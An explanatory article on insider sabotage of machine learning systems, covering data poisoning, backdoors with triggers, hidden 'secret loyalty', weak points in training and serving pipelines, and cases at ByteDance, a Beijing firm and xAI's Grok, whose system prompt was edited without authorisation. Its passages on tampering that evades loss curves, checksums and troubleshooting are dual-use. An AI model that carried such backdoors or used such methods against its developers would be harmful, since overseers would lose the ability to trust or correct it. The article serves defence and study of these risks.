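# Insider sabotage and deliberate malicious code in machine learning systems

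## What insider sabotage means in a machine learning system

Insider sabotage is deliberate damage to a system by someone its owner trusts with access. In a machine learning system, the saboteur can target the code that trains a model, the training data, the finished model, or the instructions that guide it in use. Employees have sabotaged ordinary software for decades, and courts have convicted many of them. The public record for AI is much shorter. It consists of a few incidents, some of them poorly documented, and a larger body of experiments in which researchers deliberately hid unwanted behaviour in a model and then tried to find or remove it.

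A machine learning model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. A training program repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps so that the model gets better at predicting the examples it sees. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line. A colleague could in principle read a hostile change to an ordinary program, but a hostile change to a model may exist only as a small difference spread over billions of weights. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, think this makes tampering with AI potentially harder to address than tampering with conventional software. Data poisoning, which means putting chosen examples into training data so that the model behaves as an attacker wants, can bias a model without leaving an obvious trace in it.

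### Who is an insider, and which acts are sabotage

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives an official definition of an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, vendors and repair staff with a badge, as well as former employees who only remember how the systems work. Knowledge alone seldom lets anyone damage a running system, so the relevant insiders for sabotage are people who have authorised access and people who have left but kept or regained access.

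One definition of *insider* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an entity that is authorised to use a system but uses it in a way that whoever granted the authorisation did not approve. By that definition, people become insiders only when they misuse their access. CISA's definition is more useful for planning, because an employer can count the people with access before anything has gone wrong. Some papers, including *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), now also apply the word to AI agents, but here it refers to people.

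CISA describes sabotage as deliberate action to harm an organisation's physical or virtual infrastructure, with examples that range from damaging equipment to deleting code. Virtual sabotage uses technical means to disrupt or stop normal business. That description fits a wiped server better than it fits the case that worries people in machine learning, where business continues as usual but the resulting model is a bit worse than it should be or does something nobody asked for. CISA revised its longer guide on insiders in September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI concerns the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, so a developer who wants guidance on damage to the model itself will probably have to look elsewhere.

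Many of the publicly known insider cases at AI companies concern theft or spying. In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room. No court has decided that charge, and OpenAI said it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Neither case concerns a system made to work worse. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in models, lists several thefts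 but only one report of sabotage, in which an intern allegedly interfered with model training at ByteDance in 2024. It also gives a reason to take insiders seriously despite such thin evidence, which is that their legitimate access spares them the elaborate break-in an outsider would need.

Intent separates sabotage from the two kinds of unintentional threat in CISA's scheme, which are negligence, where an insider knows the rules and ignores them, and accidents, such as mistyping an address. The same act can be sabotage or negligence. CISA lists noncompliance with IT procedures as an example of sabotage, but it also describes negligence as ignoring policy. An engineer who skips a review and adds code that corrupts a training run might have been lazy, rushed or hostile, and the code would look the same in each case. Malicious code is code that someone writes or alters to cause harm its owner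 has not agreed to, and evidence of that intent has to come from outside the code. CISA mentions grievances over a missed promotion or a dismissal as common motives. A fault that keeps coming back after colleagues have fixed it is also stronger evidence of intent than a single fault.

A harmful change to a model is not sabotage if the owner agreed to it. If the responsible managers approve a weaker safety filter to make a product faster, and the product then goes wrong, they have made a bad decision but have not committed sabotage. This distinction is harder to draw for senior leaders. Banerjee and Aarne point out that they can often override security controls and justify unusual access as a business need, so the same person may give approval and abuse it. The law is also unsettled, at least in the United States. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether the Computer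 Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute, covers employees who subvert a model through access they legitimately hold.

### Integrity, availability and the two kinds of attack on a model

Information security classifies harms by the property they violate. Confidentiality means that weights, training data, user inputs and other secrets stay secret. Integrity means that data and systems remain authentic, with no unauthorised changes. Availability means that the system works when people need it. Ding's thefts broke confidentiality. An insider who deletes a cluster's files attacks availability and is likely to be noticed within minutes, while altering training data attacks integrity and may never be noticed.

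Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity is neglected compared with confidentiality and availability. Firms lose revenue as soon as a system goes down, so they protect availability without prompting. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report, provides a threat model and a set of defences for confidentiality. Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for integrity. Their point about incentives seems right, though real sabotage often affects more than one of these properties. For example, a saboteur might tamper with code (integrity) so that a training run fails at random and wastes the cluster's time (availability).

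Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into model sabotage and model subversion. Model sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more costly to run. Model subversion makes a model act for the attacker. Its mildest form is a political slant, which evaluators can find by asking about politics often enough. A worse form is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that is set off by a particular input, the trigger. A backdoor can stay dormant through every test that lacks the trigger. The worst form would be a "secret loyalty", where a model pursues the attacker's interests across many situations without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged the models of the time incapable of this, but expected that models would be capable of it in the near future.

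They regard model sabotage as relatively easy to detect through benchmarks and performance monitoring. This is convincing for a finished model with a known standard to meet, but less so for a model still in development, because nobody knows in advance exactly how good it should be. If it performs slightly worse than forecast, the team may well assume the forecast was wrong.

The scheme also excludes attacks that introduce bugs or inefficiencies into training infrastructure, although the paper calls them "quite plausible" and its definition of integrity includes the infrastructure for training and serving a model. This omission matters because the ByteDance case, as reported, looks like an attack of about this sort.

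### Who can change what, from data to product

Outsiders know little about any given developer's internal permissions, partly for good reason. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies report on their insider safeguards to regulators in confidence, because a public version could guide a malicious insider. The common pattern of permissions is clear enough, though details will differ between firms.

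Work on a large model starts with data engineers, who gather text, images and code, much of it from the public internet, and run filters to remove junk, duplicates and suspected poison. They can change both what goes in and how it is filtered. Outsiders can also reach this stage by publishing material and hoping that a developer collects it. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control what survives the filtering. An insider who knows the filters is more likely to succeed. In either case, the effects of a bad change appear late, because data may sit in storage for weeks before training begins and will affect the model noticeably only once training is well along, if anyone looks for it.

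Training code feeds data to the model and computes each adjustment of the weights. Researchers and engineers write it using shared libraries maintained by other teams or by volunteers outside the company. A large error stops the run or makes the loss (a measure of the model's prediction error) rise sharply, so the engineer on duty notices it quickly. A slight error only makes an experiment's results a little worse, and the researcher may conclude that the idea being tested doesn't work.

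Most of the public evidence concerns permission to read code rather than permission to change it. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters report published by The Indian Express, cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI stored most of its code in one repository that anyone with code access could see, which matters mainly for theft. The sources also said that staff often modified internal testing tools and that the changes did not always get a security test, which is more relevant to sabotage. OpenAI replied that it keeps the weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

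The training run takes place on a cluster of processors, with thousands for a large model. Administrators and infrastructure engineers control the scheduler, the network and the storage. If the developer rents its machines, the cloud provider's staff also have some control. A shutdown is immediately obvious, but intermittent slowness is harder to interpret because hardware failures are common in clusters this large even without sabotage.

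During training, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the current weights from which training can resume. Anyone with write access to where they are stored could alter one. Banerjee and Aarne argue that crude tampering is easy to notice because developers log the loss at each checkpoint, and a sudden deterioration does not fit the curve. They worry more about someone replacing the legitimate weights with those of another model, and suggest that developers sign checkpoints and compare checksums, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. Comparing checksums works well for a finished model, but the weights change at every step during training, so there is no stable checksum to compare against.

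Post-training turns the raw model into a usable assistant, using a much smaller collection of worked examples, human ratings and practice tasks. Researchers and the contractors who write and rate examples can change this material. Most of it is private, so Banerjee and Aarne think that poisoning it generally requires inside access. They also suspect that companies vet it less strictly than web data because companies have worried mainly about outsiders. Delaney and colleagues list further targets for sabotage, including training data written by existing models, the simulated environments in which a model practises, and the AI graders that score its answers. Damage at any of these points becomes apparent late, and they warn that it could compound over time.

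Sabotaging a model's evaluation leaves the model unchanged but removes the means of noticing its faults. The people who write the tests and record the results can do this, and a test error that makes the model look better may go unquestioned for a long time.

When a model is ready for use, product staff write its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Changing the prompt takes only a text edit, with no training, and the change takes effect in the next conversation. If it is blatant, users will complain within hours, but a subtle change can last longer. Banerjee and Aarne note that a malicious system prompt could also supply the trigger for a backdoor already in the weights.

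Operations engineers run the serving system, which loads the weights onto many machines and answers requests. They can change which users get which version of the model. Unlike an outage, the wrong weights may not be noticed immediately unless someone regularly checks the fingerprint of what is running. Other firms build products on the model. Their engineers usually cannot change or inspect the weights, so they inherit any earlier problems and see only strange behaviour in their own software.

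### Complexity, coupling and slack

How much harm a bad change does depends on how fast it spreads and whether anyone can stop it. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and ships. In his terms, a system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. It has tight coupling when one step follows another so quickly and rigidly that nobody can pause, step in or substitute something else. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have serious accidents, however careful the staff.

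His everyday example is a morning when you have a job interview in town. Someone has left the coffee pot on the stove and it has cracked, so you hunt for another, run late, and in your hurry lock your keys inside the flat. A friend has the spare key. The neighbour's car is out of order. A labour dispute has stopped the buses, so there are no taxis left either. The interview can't be postponed, which is the tight coupling. The coffee pot affected the car keys, a connection nobody would have drawn on a diagram, and that is the interactive complexity. The bus and the taxi looked like two independent backups, but one dispute removed both.

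Perrow's theory is about accidents, in which several small faults have to coincide by bad luck. An insider who knows the system can choose the fault and where to put it, so the theory, if anything, understates the danger from sabotage. Perrow also had no way to measure his two scales and placed industries on them by judgement, and applying his terms to an AI pipeline requires judgement too.

There is little doubt that machine learning systems are complex. A model's behaviour comes from data that no one has read in full, and if training and evaluation use the same library, one fault can corrupt both the model and its test.

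Coupling in the pipeline is tightest inside a training run, where processors typically exchange results at every step and each step builds on the last, so a wrong number from one machine can reach the shared weights within seconds. System prompts and serving are nearly as tightly coupled if a company sends a change to all its users at once. Releasing the change to a few users first loosens the coupling.

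A team can inspect stored data before training starts and test a finished model before releasing it. Delaney and colleagues cite a gap between completion and release of roughly six months for GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. For GPT-5, contractors are known to have spent three weeks on safety testing, though internal testing may have lasted longer. This delay protects the public more than the developer, because staff are already using the new model before its release. If they use it to write code or training data for the next model, a fault can pass to that model before any customer has seen it.

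Checkpoints probably provide the most valuable margin for error, since a team that finds a fault can go back to the last good copy and lose days of work instead of months. But the team has to know which copy was the last good one, and a fault that shows late may be older than every checkpoint still in storage. Restoring a checkpoint also doesn't undo changes to the surrounding code or data, so if the bad change is still there, the new run will go wrong in the same way. Banerjee and Aarne discuss recording far more at each step, including the data batch, the random seeds and the weights before and after the update, but concede that storage would likely become a major bottleneck. Even with such records, training is not exactly repeatable, so an auditor who reruns it and gets a different model will struggle to tell whether sabotage or chance caused the difference.

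## Tampering with model training at ByteDance, 2024

The only report of sabotage on the TrojAI programme's list concerns ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance accused an intern, Tian Keyu, of interfering with his colleagues' model training in the summer of 2024. He denied it at the time, but admitted to a narrower version of the accusation in an interview with Bloomberg in October 2026. Bloomberg also reported the outcome of ByteDance's lawsuit against him. Many claims about the case go beyond what either side has said publicly.

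### From the dismissal to the judgment

ByteDance said the interference took place in June and July 2024. Tian was then a student at Peking University and an intern in ByteDance's commercial products and technology department. The company ended his internship in August, told his university and left it to discipline him. The matter stayed out of the news until October, when a message spread through WeChat groups. According to the message, an intern at a leading technology company had put destructive code into the training of a large model, affecting more than 8,000 GPUs and costing tens of millions of dollars.

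ByteDance replied on 19 October with a post on Toutiao, its own news platform. It confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who "maliciously interfered" with model training, but said he had belonged to the commercial technology team and had no experience at its AI Lab. It denied any effect on its online business, commercial projects or large models, and called the figures for GPUs and losses "seriously exaggerated", as Rogelberg (2024) reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*. The article's full headline states as fact that the intern caused $10 million in damages, but the text attributes that number to social media posts.

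On 5 November ByteDance described the case to all staff in a disciplinary notice. It also reported Tian to two Chinese industry alliances against corporate fraud. Later that month the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted a civil suit in which the company sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), another 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology, according to Wang and Jin in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. Lawsuits between companies and employees are common in China, but Mo and Goh, reporting for Reuters, noted that suing an intern for such a large sum is unusual. In *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, Chen cites an unnamed source inside ByteDance who said the company sued because Tian had kept denying any wrongdoing during the investigations.

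About a week after news of the suit, NeurIPS, one of the main academic conferences in machine learning, gave a best-paper award to a paper on image generation with Tian as the first of its five authors. According to Yicai, a Chinese business news service, the paper came from Peking University and the ByteDance department whose training he was accused of disrupting. The award has no bearing on whether he did it, but it does show that he was a productive researcher whose work the department was happy to publish. A manager looking for a disgruntled underperformer would probably not have suspected him.

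The outcome of the suit became widely known only with the Bloomberg interview. The court found that Tian had breached his contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and deprived him of all his wages. Two Chinese-language summaries of the interview, IT之家's *挑战李飞飞* and 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*, both report this ruling, but neither gives its date or the court's reasoning. The award is a sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for. By the time of the interview, Tian had raised nearly $30 million for a start-up at a valuation of $200 million, and some of its ten staff had also worked at ByteDance.

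### Who alleges what

ByteDance said in a public statement in October 2024 that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training jobs of one research project. The statement did not include the method, the number of machines or an estimate of the loss.

In a more specific internal notice, reported by 聯合新聞網 in *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, ByteDance wrote that Tian was unhappy with how his team allocated its resources, and that he wrote and altered code to attack the training jobs of the team's research project, which wasted computing resources. Several other outlets give much the same wording, but this is weak corroboration because they all describe one document from one party to the dispute. The motive is less settled than the notice suggests. The unnamed head of an AI institution told Yicai that the quarrel was about technical direction as well as resources, and ByteDance had not confirmed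 its exact cause.

The most detailed claims come from anonymous sources and may be true, but no named witness has publicly backed them. Wu, a reporter for the technology site TechNode, cites a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the intern exploited a weakness in software from Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing models, to put destructive code into models that ByteDance's staff shared. By that account, training then became unstable and fell short of expectations, and an internal machine learning team could not work out why. An anonymous account that circulated online, apparently from colleagues, also alleges that he altered the source code of a shared training library, stopped experiments at random and kept adjusting the interference as colleagues tried to trace it. Social media posts added that he sat in meetings about the problem and pretended to know nothing.

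Tian's own account has changed. In 2024 he repeatedly denied the accusation, blamed another intern and complained to the police of defamation, according to a company insider who spoke to Yicai. According to IT之家's summary of the 2026 interview, he conceded that he had acted wrongly. He said he had shut down another intern's running program to free computing power for other researchers, and described this as a tit-for-tat act that he would handle more wisely today. am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元* gives a harsher version, in which he admits to deliberately contaminating other people's training because he thought their projects less valuable and wanted the computing power for himself. That article reprints another outlet's story, which cites a third outlet's account of Bloomberg. The milder version deserves more weight because two reports that rely on fewer intermediaries agree on it.

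It matters whether the intern stopped a colleague's program or altered code, because the colleague will notice a stopped program, whereas altered code can waste weeks while everything appears to run. The judgment does not clearly settle which happened. ByteDance had asked for compensation for "infringement losses" (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training*), but the court reportedly found a breach of contract, which an intern could presumably commit just by shutting down someone else's job.

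Tian therefore very likely interfered deliberately with at least one colleague's work. ByteDance's claim that he also tampered with code is plausible, because the company made it in writing to all its staff and then went to court, but he has not clearly admitted it. The details about shared libraries and evasive code remain rumour. Many Chinese commentators call the case "poisoning", which is misleading because none of these allegations concerns training data. ByteDance also does not say that he planted hidden behaviour in a finished model.

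### Why engineers suspect the hardware first

If an internal team failed to find the cause, as Jiemian reported, it was not necessarily careless. Large training runs often fail. Meta's 2024 technical report on its Llama 3 models says that a training run on 16,384 GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times over a 54-day period, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78 per cent of the stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults and about 13 per cent to software bugs. Automatic restarts dealt with most of them, and engineers had to intervene heavily only three times. These figures are more than two years old, and newer chips may do better or worse, but they give an idea of how often failures normally occur.

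A training run like Meta's ordinarily stops nearly eight times a day, and if the failures are independent, chance alone will move the daily count up or down by about three. If a saboteur added one stop a day, an engineer who only counted stops would need about a month of data before the extra ones stood out clearly. In practice engineers also look at the cause of each stop, which should shorten this a good deal. But after several hundred hardware faults and no saboteurs, it is sensible for them to suspect the hardware first, and they will be right almost every time.

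Routine hardware failures explain the ByteDance team's reported confusion only if the project was unusually large or the tampering did something other than stop jobs. ByteDance said the interference affected one research project, and research projects usually run on far fewer chips than a flagship model. If stops rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a job on 256 GPUs would fail on its own about once every eight days. One extra stop a day would then produce about eight stops in the first week instead of one, and the team would not have blamed the hardware for long.

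According to 聯合新聞網, the quality of the trained models rose and fell for no reason that anyone could find. Such swings are harder to investigate than crashes because they produce no error message. Results also vary by chance in runs that no one has tampered with, and a new method has no known score to compare them with.

Researchers can look for the cause by repeating an old experiment with a known result. If the old result no longer comes out, the fault probably lies in the shared machines or software rather than in the new idea. This test takes computing time that the team would rather spend on new work, and researchers are unlikely to run it until they have ruled out the explanations they prefer. If the altered code is in a shared library, a colleague who repeats the experiment with that library will get the same bad result and appear to confirm it.

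Troubleshooting also relies on the fault not changing in response to the tests. With a bad memory chip, each test rules something out. If the anonymous allegations are right, the person responsible could change something after each test, and he learned of the team's progress from the meetings where they compared notes. Engineers who assumed the fault was accidental could spend weeks getting nowhere under those conditions, though a fault that changed whenever they got close to it would also be their best evidence that a person was involved.

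### What it costs to return to a checkpoint

The computing cost of throwing away bad training is N × t × p, where N is the number of GPUs, t is the number of hours since the last checkpoint that the team trusts, and p is the hourly price of one GPU. The table uses an illustrative price of $2. It takes its figure of 8,000 GPUs from the rumour that ByteDance disputes, but uses it only as a round number for a large cluster.

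| Situation | GPUs | Hours of training lost | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash half an hour after the last checkpoint | 8,000 | 0.5 | $8,000 |
| Fault that the team finds after a day | 8,000 | 24 | $384,000 |
| Fault that the team finds after two weeks | 8,000 | 336 | $5,376,000 |
| The same two weeks on a small project | 256 | 336 | $172,032 |

A hidden fault makes every checkpoint saved since it began suspect, so the loss grows until someone notices. In this example, the same cluster loses 672 times as much from two weeks of undetected corruption as from one crash. The loss also depends on the number of GPUs, which a saboteur's colleagues can do little to change, but they have some control over how soon they look for faults.

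ByteDance called the rumoured loss of "tens of millions" of dollars exaggerated, which looks fair. At the same rough rate of $384,000 a day, losing $20 million would take 52 days in which all 8,000 GPUs did nothing useful, and June and July together have only 61 days. It is hard to believe that the company would have let a cluster of that size produce almost nothing for that long. The figure would be more plausible at a higher hourly price per GPU or if it included the value of delayed products.

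ByteDance's claim also allows a rough estimate of the computing power lost. Lawyers cited by TechNode thought that the 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) matched direct losses such as wasted computing power. At $2 per GPU-hour, that sum buys 550,000 GPU-hours, enough to run about 375 GPUs continuously through June and July. That would be a substantial research project, but the same sum would cover 8,000 GPUs for only about three days. This is a guess about scale, because ByteDance has not published how it calculated the claim, may pay less than $2 per GPU-hour on its own machines, and had reason to ask for the largest amount it could defend. The much smaller award does not establish the true loss either, because damages for breach of contract can depend on the contract's terms and on what an intern can reasonably be made to pay.

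The harm also goes beyond wasted computing. Researchers may spend time hunting for a bug that isn't in their code, or abandon a good idea. If they publish or build on a result from a corrupted run, other people will waste time as well. All of this can happen on a small project with a modest computing bill. For example, stopping a 256-GPU job an hour after its last checkpoint wastes only $512 of computing, and a researcher's lost morning may easily cost more.

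### The deletion of 89 TB in Beijing

A second Chinese case went to a criminal court, and its record is much clearer. In August 2026 China's top prosecution office publicised what it called Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, is a short AI-generated summary. The Chinese press accounts behind the story, which trace back to the prosecutors' own newspaper, give much more detail.

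The fullest account is 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). The engineer, whom the reports identify only by the surname Wang, joined a Beijing technology company in 2024 and worked on AI-generated short dramas. Between 23 July and 5 August that year, his department told its staff three times to move their files from one server cluster to another, and warned that they would then lose access to the old one. Wang acknowledged the message. On the afternoon of 3 September, he logged in to the old cluster with his previous account and password, which still worked. He looked for his own department's files and found none, then tried to list the files of the department that made AI games. When the system was slow to respond, he ran a command to delete them all with the highest administrator privileges, and went home.

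The deletion ran for 17 hours before maintenance staff noticed and stopped it. By then it had removed 89 terabytes, including training material the games department had collected over years and its models for generating 3D objects and rendering images. All training stopped while the company tried to recover. If the deletion ran at a steady pace, it removed about five terabytes an hour, so stopping it after an hour would have saved roughly 94 per cent of the deleted data.

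Wang did not deny deleting the files, but said he had thought nobody needed them any more. Prosecutors cited private messages showing that he had agreed to let an acquaintance surnamed Gao run models on the company's computers. They concluded that he had deleted the games department's data to make room for Gao's. More than a month later, he wrote to Gao that he would dare to do it again. The messages are strong evidence that he wanted the space, but less direct evidence that he knew the files were still in use. However, he had just searched for another department's directory by name, so he can hardly have believed that the files were his to delete.

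On 4 March 2026 the trial court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system, and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) in compensation. An appeal court upheld the judgment on 26 June, according to 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026). The compensation covers the labour and computing used to repair the data, according to 北京新闻's *程序员为干私活，恶意删除公司海量AI核心数据，被判五年十个月* (2026), which suggests that the company could restore or rebuild much of it. The figure would not include the value of the time lost while the department's research was halted.

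Wang and Tian seem to have had similar motives. Wang wanted storage and computing power for a private job. Tian says he wanted computing power for other researchers, and ByteDance says he resented how his team allocated it. There is no sign that either wanted to help a competitor or make a model dangerous. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that AI companies should worry about disputes over scarce computing power as well as spies and employees with a grudge over a missed promotion.

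The two cases differ most in how easy they were to notice and prove. Wang's employer could see that the files were gone, stop the command and identify the account that had issued it. Only his intention remained open to dispute, and his messages largely established it. ByteDance had to show first that a person had caused its training to go wrong, and then that the person was Tian rather than the other intern he blamed. This may partly explain why Wang went to prison over 204,000 yuan of repairs while Tian lost a civil suit and owed more than twice that amount, although the choice between criminal and civil proceedings could have had other causes.

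After destruction on Wang's scale, the owner can also see what to repair. The company knew which department's files were missing and roughly when they had disappeared, so it could look for older copies and restart training. If someone had instead altered a small part of the games department's training data, the total would still have been 89 terabytes and the maintenance staff would have had no runaway command to stop. When the department discovered the problem, perhaps months later, it would have had to work out which files it couldn't trust and how many of its models had already been trained on them before choosing a checkpoint to go back to.

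## Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions, 2025

A bad change to a system prompt is much easier to undo than damage to a model or its training data, because the owner only has to restore the old text. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now called SpaceXAI), had to do this twice in the first half of 2025, and each time it blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions of its chatbot, Grok. It did not say who made either change, and almost everything known about the changes comes from its own short statements.

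### How one edit reaches every user

Each time a user sends a message, the serving system places the system prompt before the conversation so far and the new message, and the model generates its answer from the whole text. xAI uses the prompt to tell Grok not to mislead people, for example, according to its safety framework (xAI, 2025). The company also trains its models to obey a hierarchy of instructions, which makes it harder for a user to override the system prompt.

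A product uses the same system prompt for all its users, so an edit affects everyone as soon as the servers load the new version. Retraining the model takes far more work. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a long training run for Grok 4.6, followed by two further stages of training.

This makes the prompt a convenient place for repairs. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, describes a repair from July 2025. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI added a few sentences to the prompt instructing the model not to trust outside sources about its identity.

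A system prompt has limited control over a model's output. According to Maginative (2025), Musk wrote that month that he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok's political extremes through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. An edit to a prompt also affects only the products that use it. xAI kept separate prompts for its website and for the Grok account that answers people on X, Musk's social network, and the edit in May was to the X account's prompt.

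### The instruction to ignore critical sources

In February 2025, about a week after the release of Grok 3, several X users noticed a new line in its system prompt telling the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real. He said an employee had added it without asking anyone at the company, thinking it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture", and that Musk was not involved.

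Babuschkin said xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, but he did not say how long it had been live. Users discovered it because xAI let them see the prompt. In a since-deleted post that Willison reproduces, Babuschkin says xAI deliberately leaves its prompts unprotected so that users can see what it asks Grok to do. The change would otherwise have been hard to spot, because a chatbot that leaves out certain sources still gives fluent answers, and a user would have to know what was missing.

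Babuschkin was half right to take the episode as a sign that the system was working. Openness allowed the change to be caught, but only after one employee had been able to alter a public product's instructions without a second person's approval.

### "White genocide" in replies about baseball

The second change was much easier to notice. xAI dated it to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May. Grok then began telling people on X about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions that received such replies, including ones about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary history and a wrestling match. CNBC reproduced the behaviour, as did Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. She posted a photograph from a dog show, asked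 whether it was true and got a reply about attacks on white farmers.

Users and journalists reported the behaviour publicly, and xAI did not say whether its own systems had detected it first. The company gave the time of the change but not when it discovered or fixed the problem. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) says the behaviour lasted a few hours, and an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025) dates the fixes to Wednesday, the day of the change. The change was therefore live for at most 21 hours and probably much less.

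xAI said it had reversed the modification, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). Restoring the prompt stopped new replies of this kind but did nothing about those already on X. Someone deleted many of them, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports, though by then users had shared screenshots. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and posted its explanation late on Thursday, nearly two days after the change.

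In a statement that VentureBeat printed in full, xAI said the modification directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", broke internal policies and got around the existing review process for prompt changes. The May incident was more serious than the one in February because somebody avoided a review process, whereas the employee in February, by Babuschkin's account, had not asked anyone. xAI didn't explain in the statement how the process was avoided or say outright that an employee was responsible, although its promise to stop employees from changing the prompt without review strongly implies that one was.

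### Whether either change was sabotage

Sabotage requires an intention to damage how a system works. By Babuschkin's account, the employee who made the February change wanted to improve Grok, or at least to please the people in charge, and skipped a step that a more experienced colleague would have taken. That would not be sabotage, and in CISA's scheme it would be closer to negligence. Babuschkin had an obvious interest in calling the change a newcomer's mistake, but the instruction favoured the company's owner, which fits his account better than it fits a grudge.

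The May change is harder to classify because nobody outside xAI knows who made it or why. Golbeck thought the near-identical replies showed that someone had written the answer into Grok's instructions and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended. If she is right, that person wanted Grok to push a view only when South Africa came up, which would be a mild case of model subversion, the political slant that Banerjee and Aarne describe. If whoever made the change wanted to embarrass xAI, it was sabotage. If an employee hoped to please Musk, who has often made similar claims about South Africa, it was the same mistake as in February, made with more determination.

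Some people doubted that the change was unauthorised. Marlow Stern, a *Rolling Stone* writer, asked Grok whether the rogue employee was Musk. Before xAI explained the change, Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI, posted that he was sure xAI would soon provide "a full and transparent explanation", then imitated Grok's replies. The investor Paul Graham wrote that the behaviour looked like a bug from a recent update. He hoped it was not, because it would be very bad if the people who control widely used AI systems edited the systems' opinions "on the fly".

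There is no public evidence that Musk ordered the change. If he or another senior manager did, it would count as a decision by the owner and not as sabotage, however bad the result. Musk's known views make the suspicion understandable, but they would also explain why an employee might have thought the edit would be welcome. Some press reports quoted Grok's own replies to users, which blamed a "rogue employee". These replies have no value as evidence, because a chatbot has no record of who edited its prompt and can only repeat or embellish its input, which by then probably included xAI's statement.

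xAI's account is plausible but thin. The time of the change and the existence of a review process are facts that the company could check in its own logs, and it had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure of its controls. Its claim that the change went against its values is a statement about itself that no outsider can verify. ByteDance at least named Tian and had to put its case to a court. Engadget noted that xAI did not even say what had happened to the staff involved.

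### A different explanation in July

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. This time xAI's account pointed to an ordinary engineering error rather than a rogue employee. It said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July an update to code the Grok bot relied on had brought back outdated instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then temporarily disabled the bot, removed the old code and restructured the system.

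This may not have been the whole cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that, over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had changed Grok's public instructions to say that it should not shy away from politically incorrect claims. Willison at first suspected that text, but xAI later blamed a different line, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison also quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame the prompt alone, since a small edit does not make other companies' models express Nazi views. His objection fits Musk's complaint about the underlying model.

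The July outputs, which xAI said were unintended, did more obvious harm than either unauthorised change. A saboteur with access to the same code could presumably have caused the same result and called it a mistake.

On 21 July, a bipartisan group of 14 senators and two members of the House of Representatives wrote to Musk (U.S. Senate, 2025). They said Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. They asked what testing xAI does before it updates Grok, whether it had followed a different process on 14 May and 4 July, whether it had seen warning signs beforehand, and which checks it had actually introduced after May. They requested written answers by 11 August.

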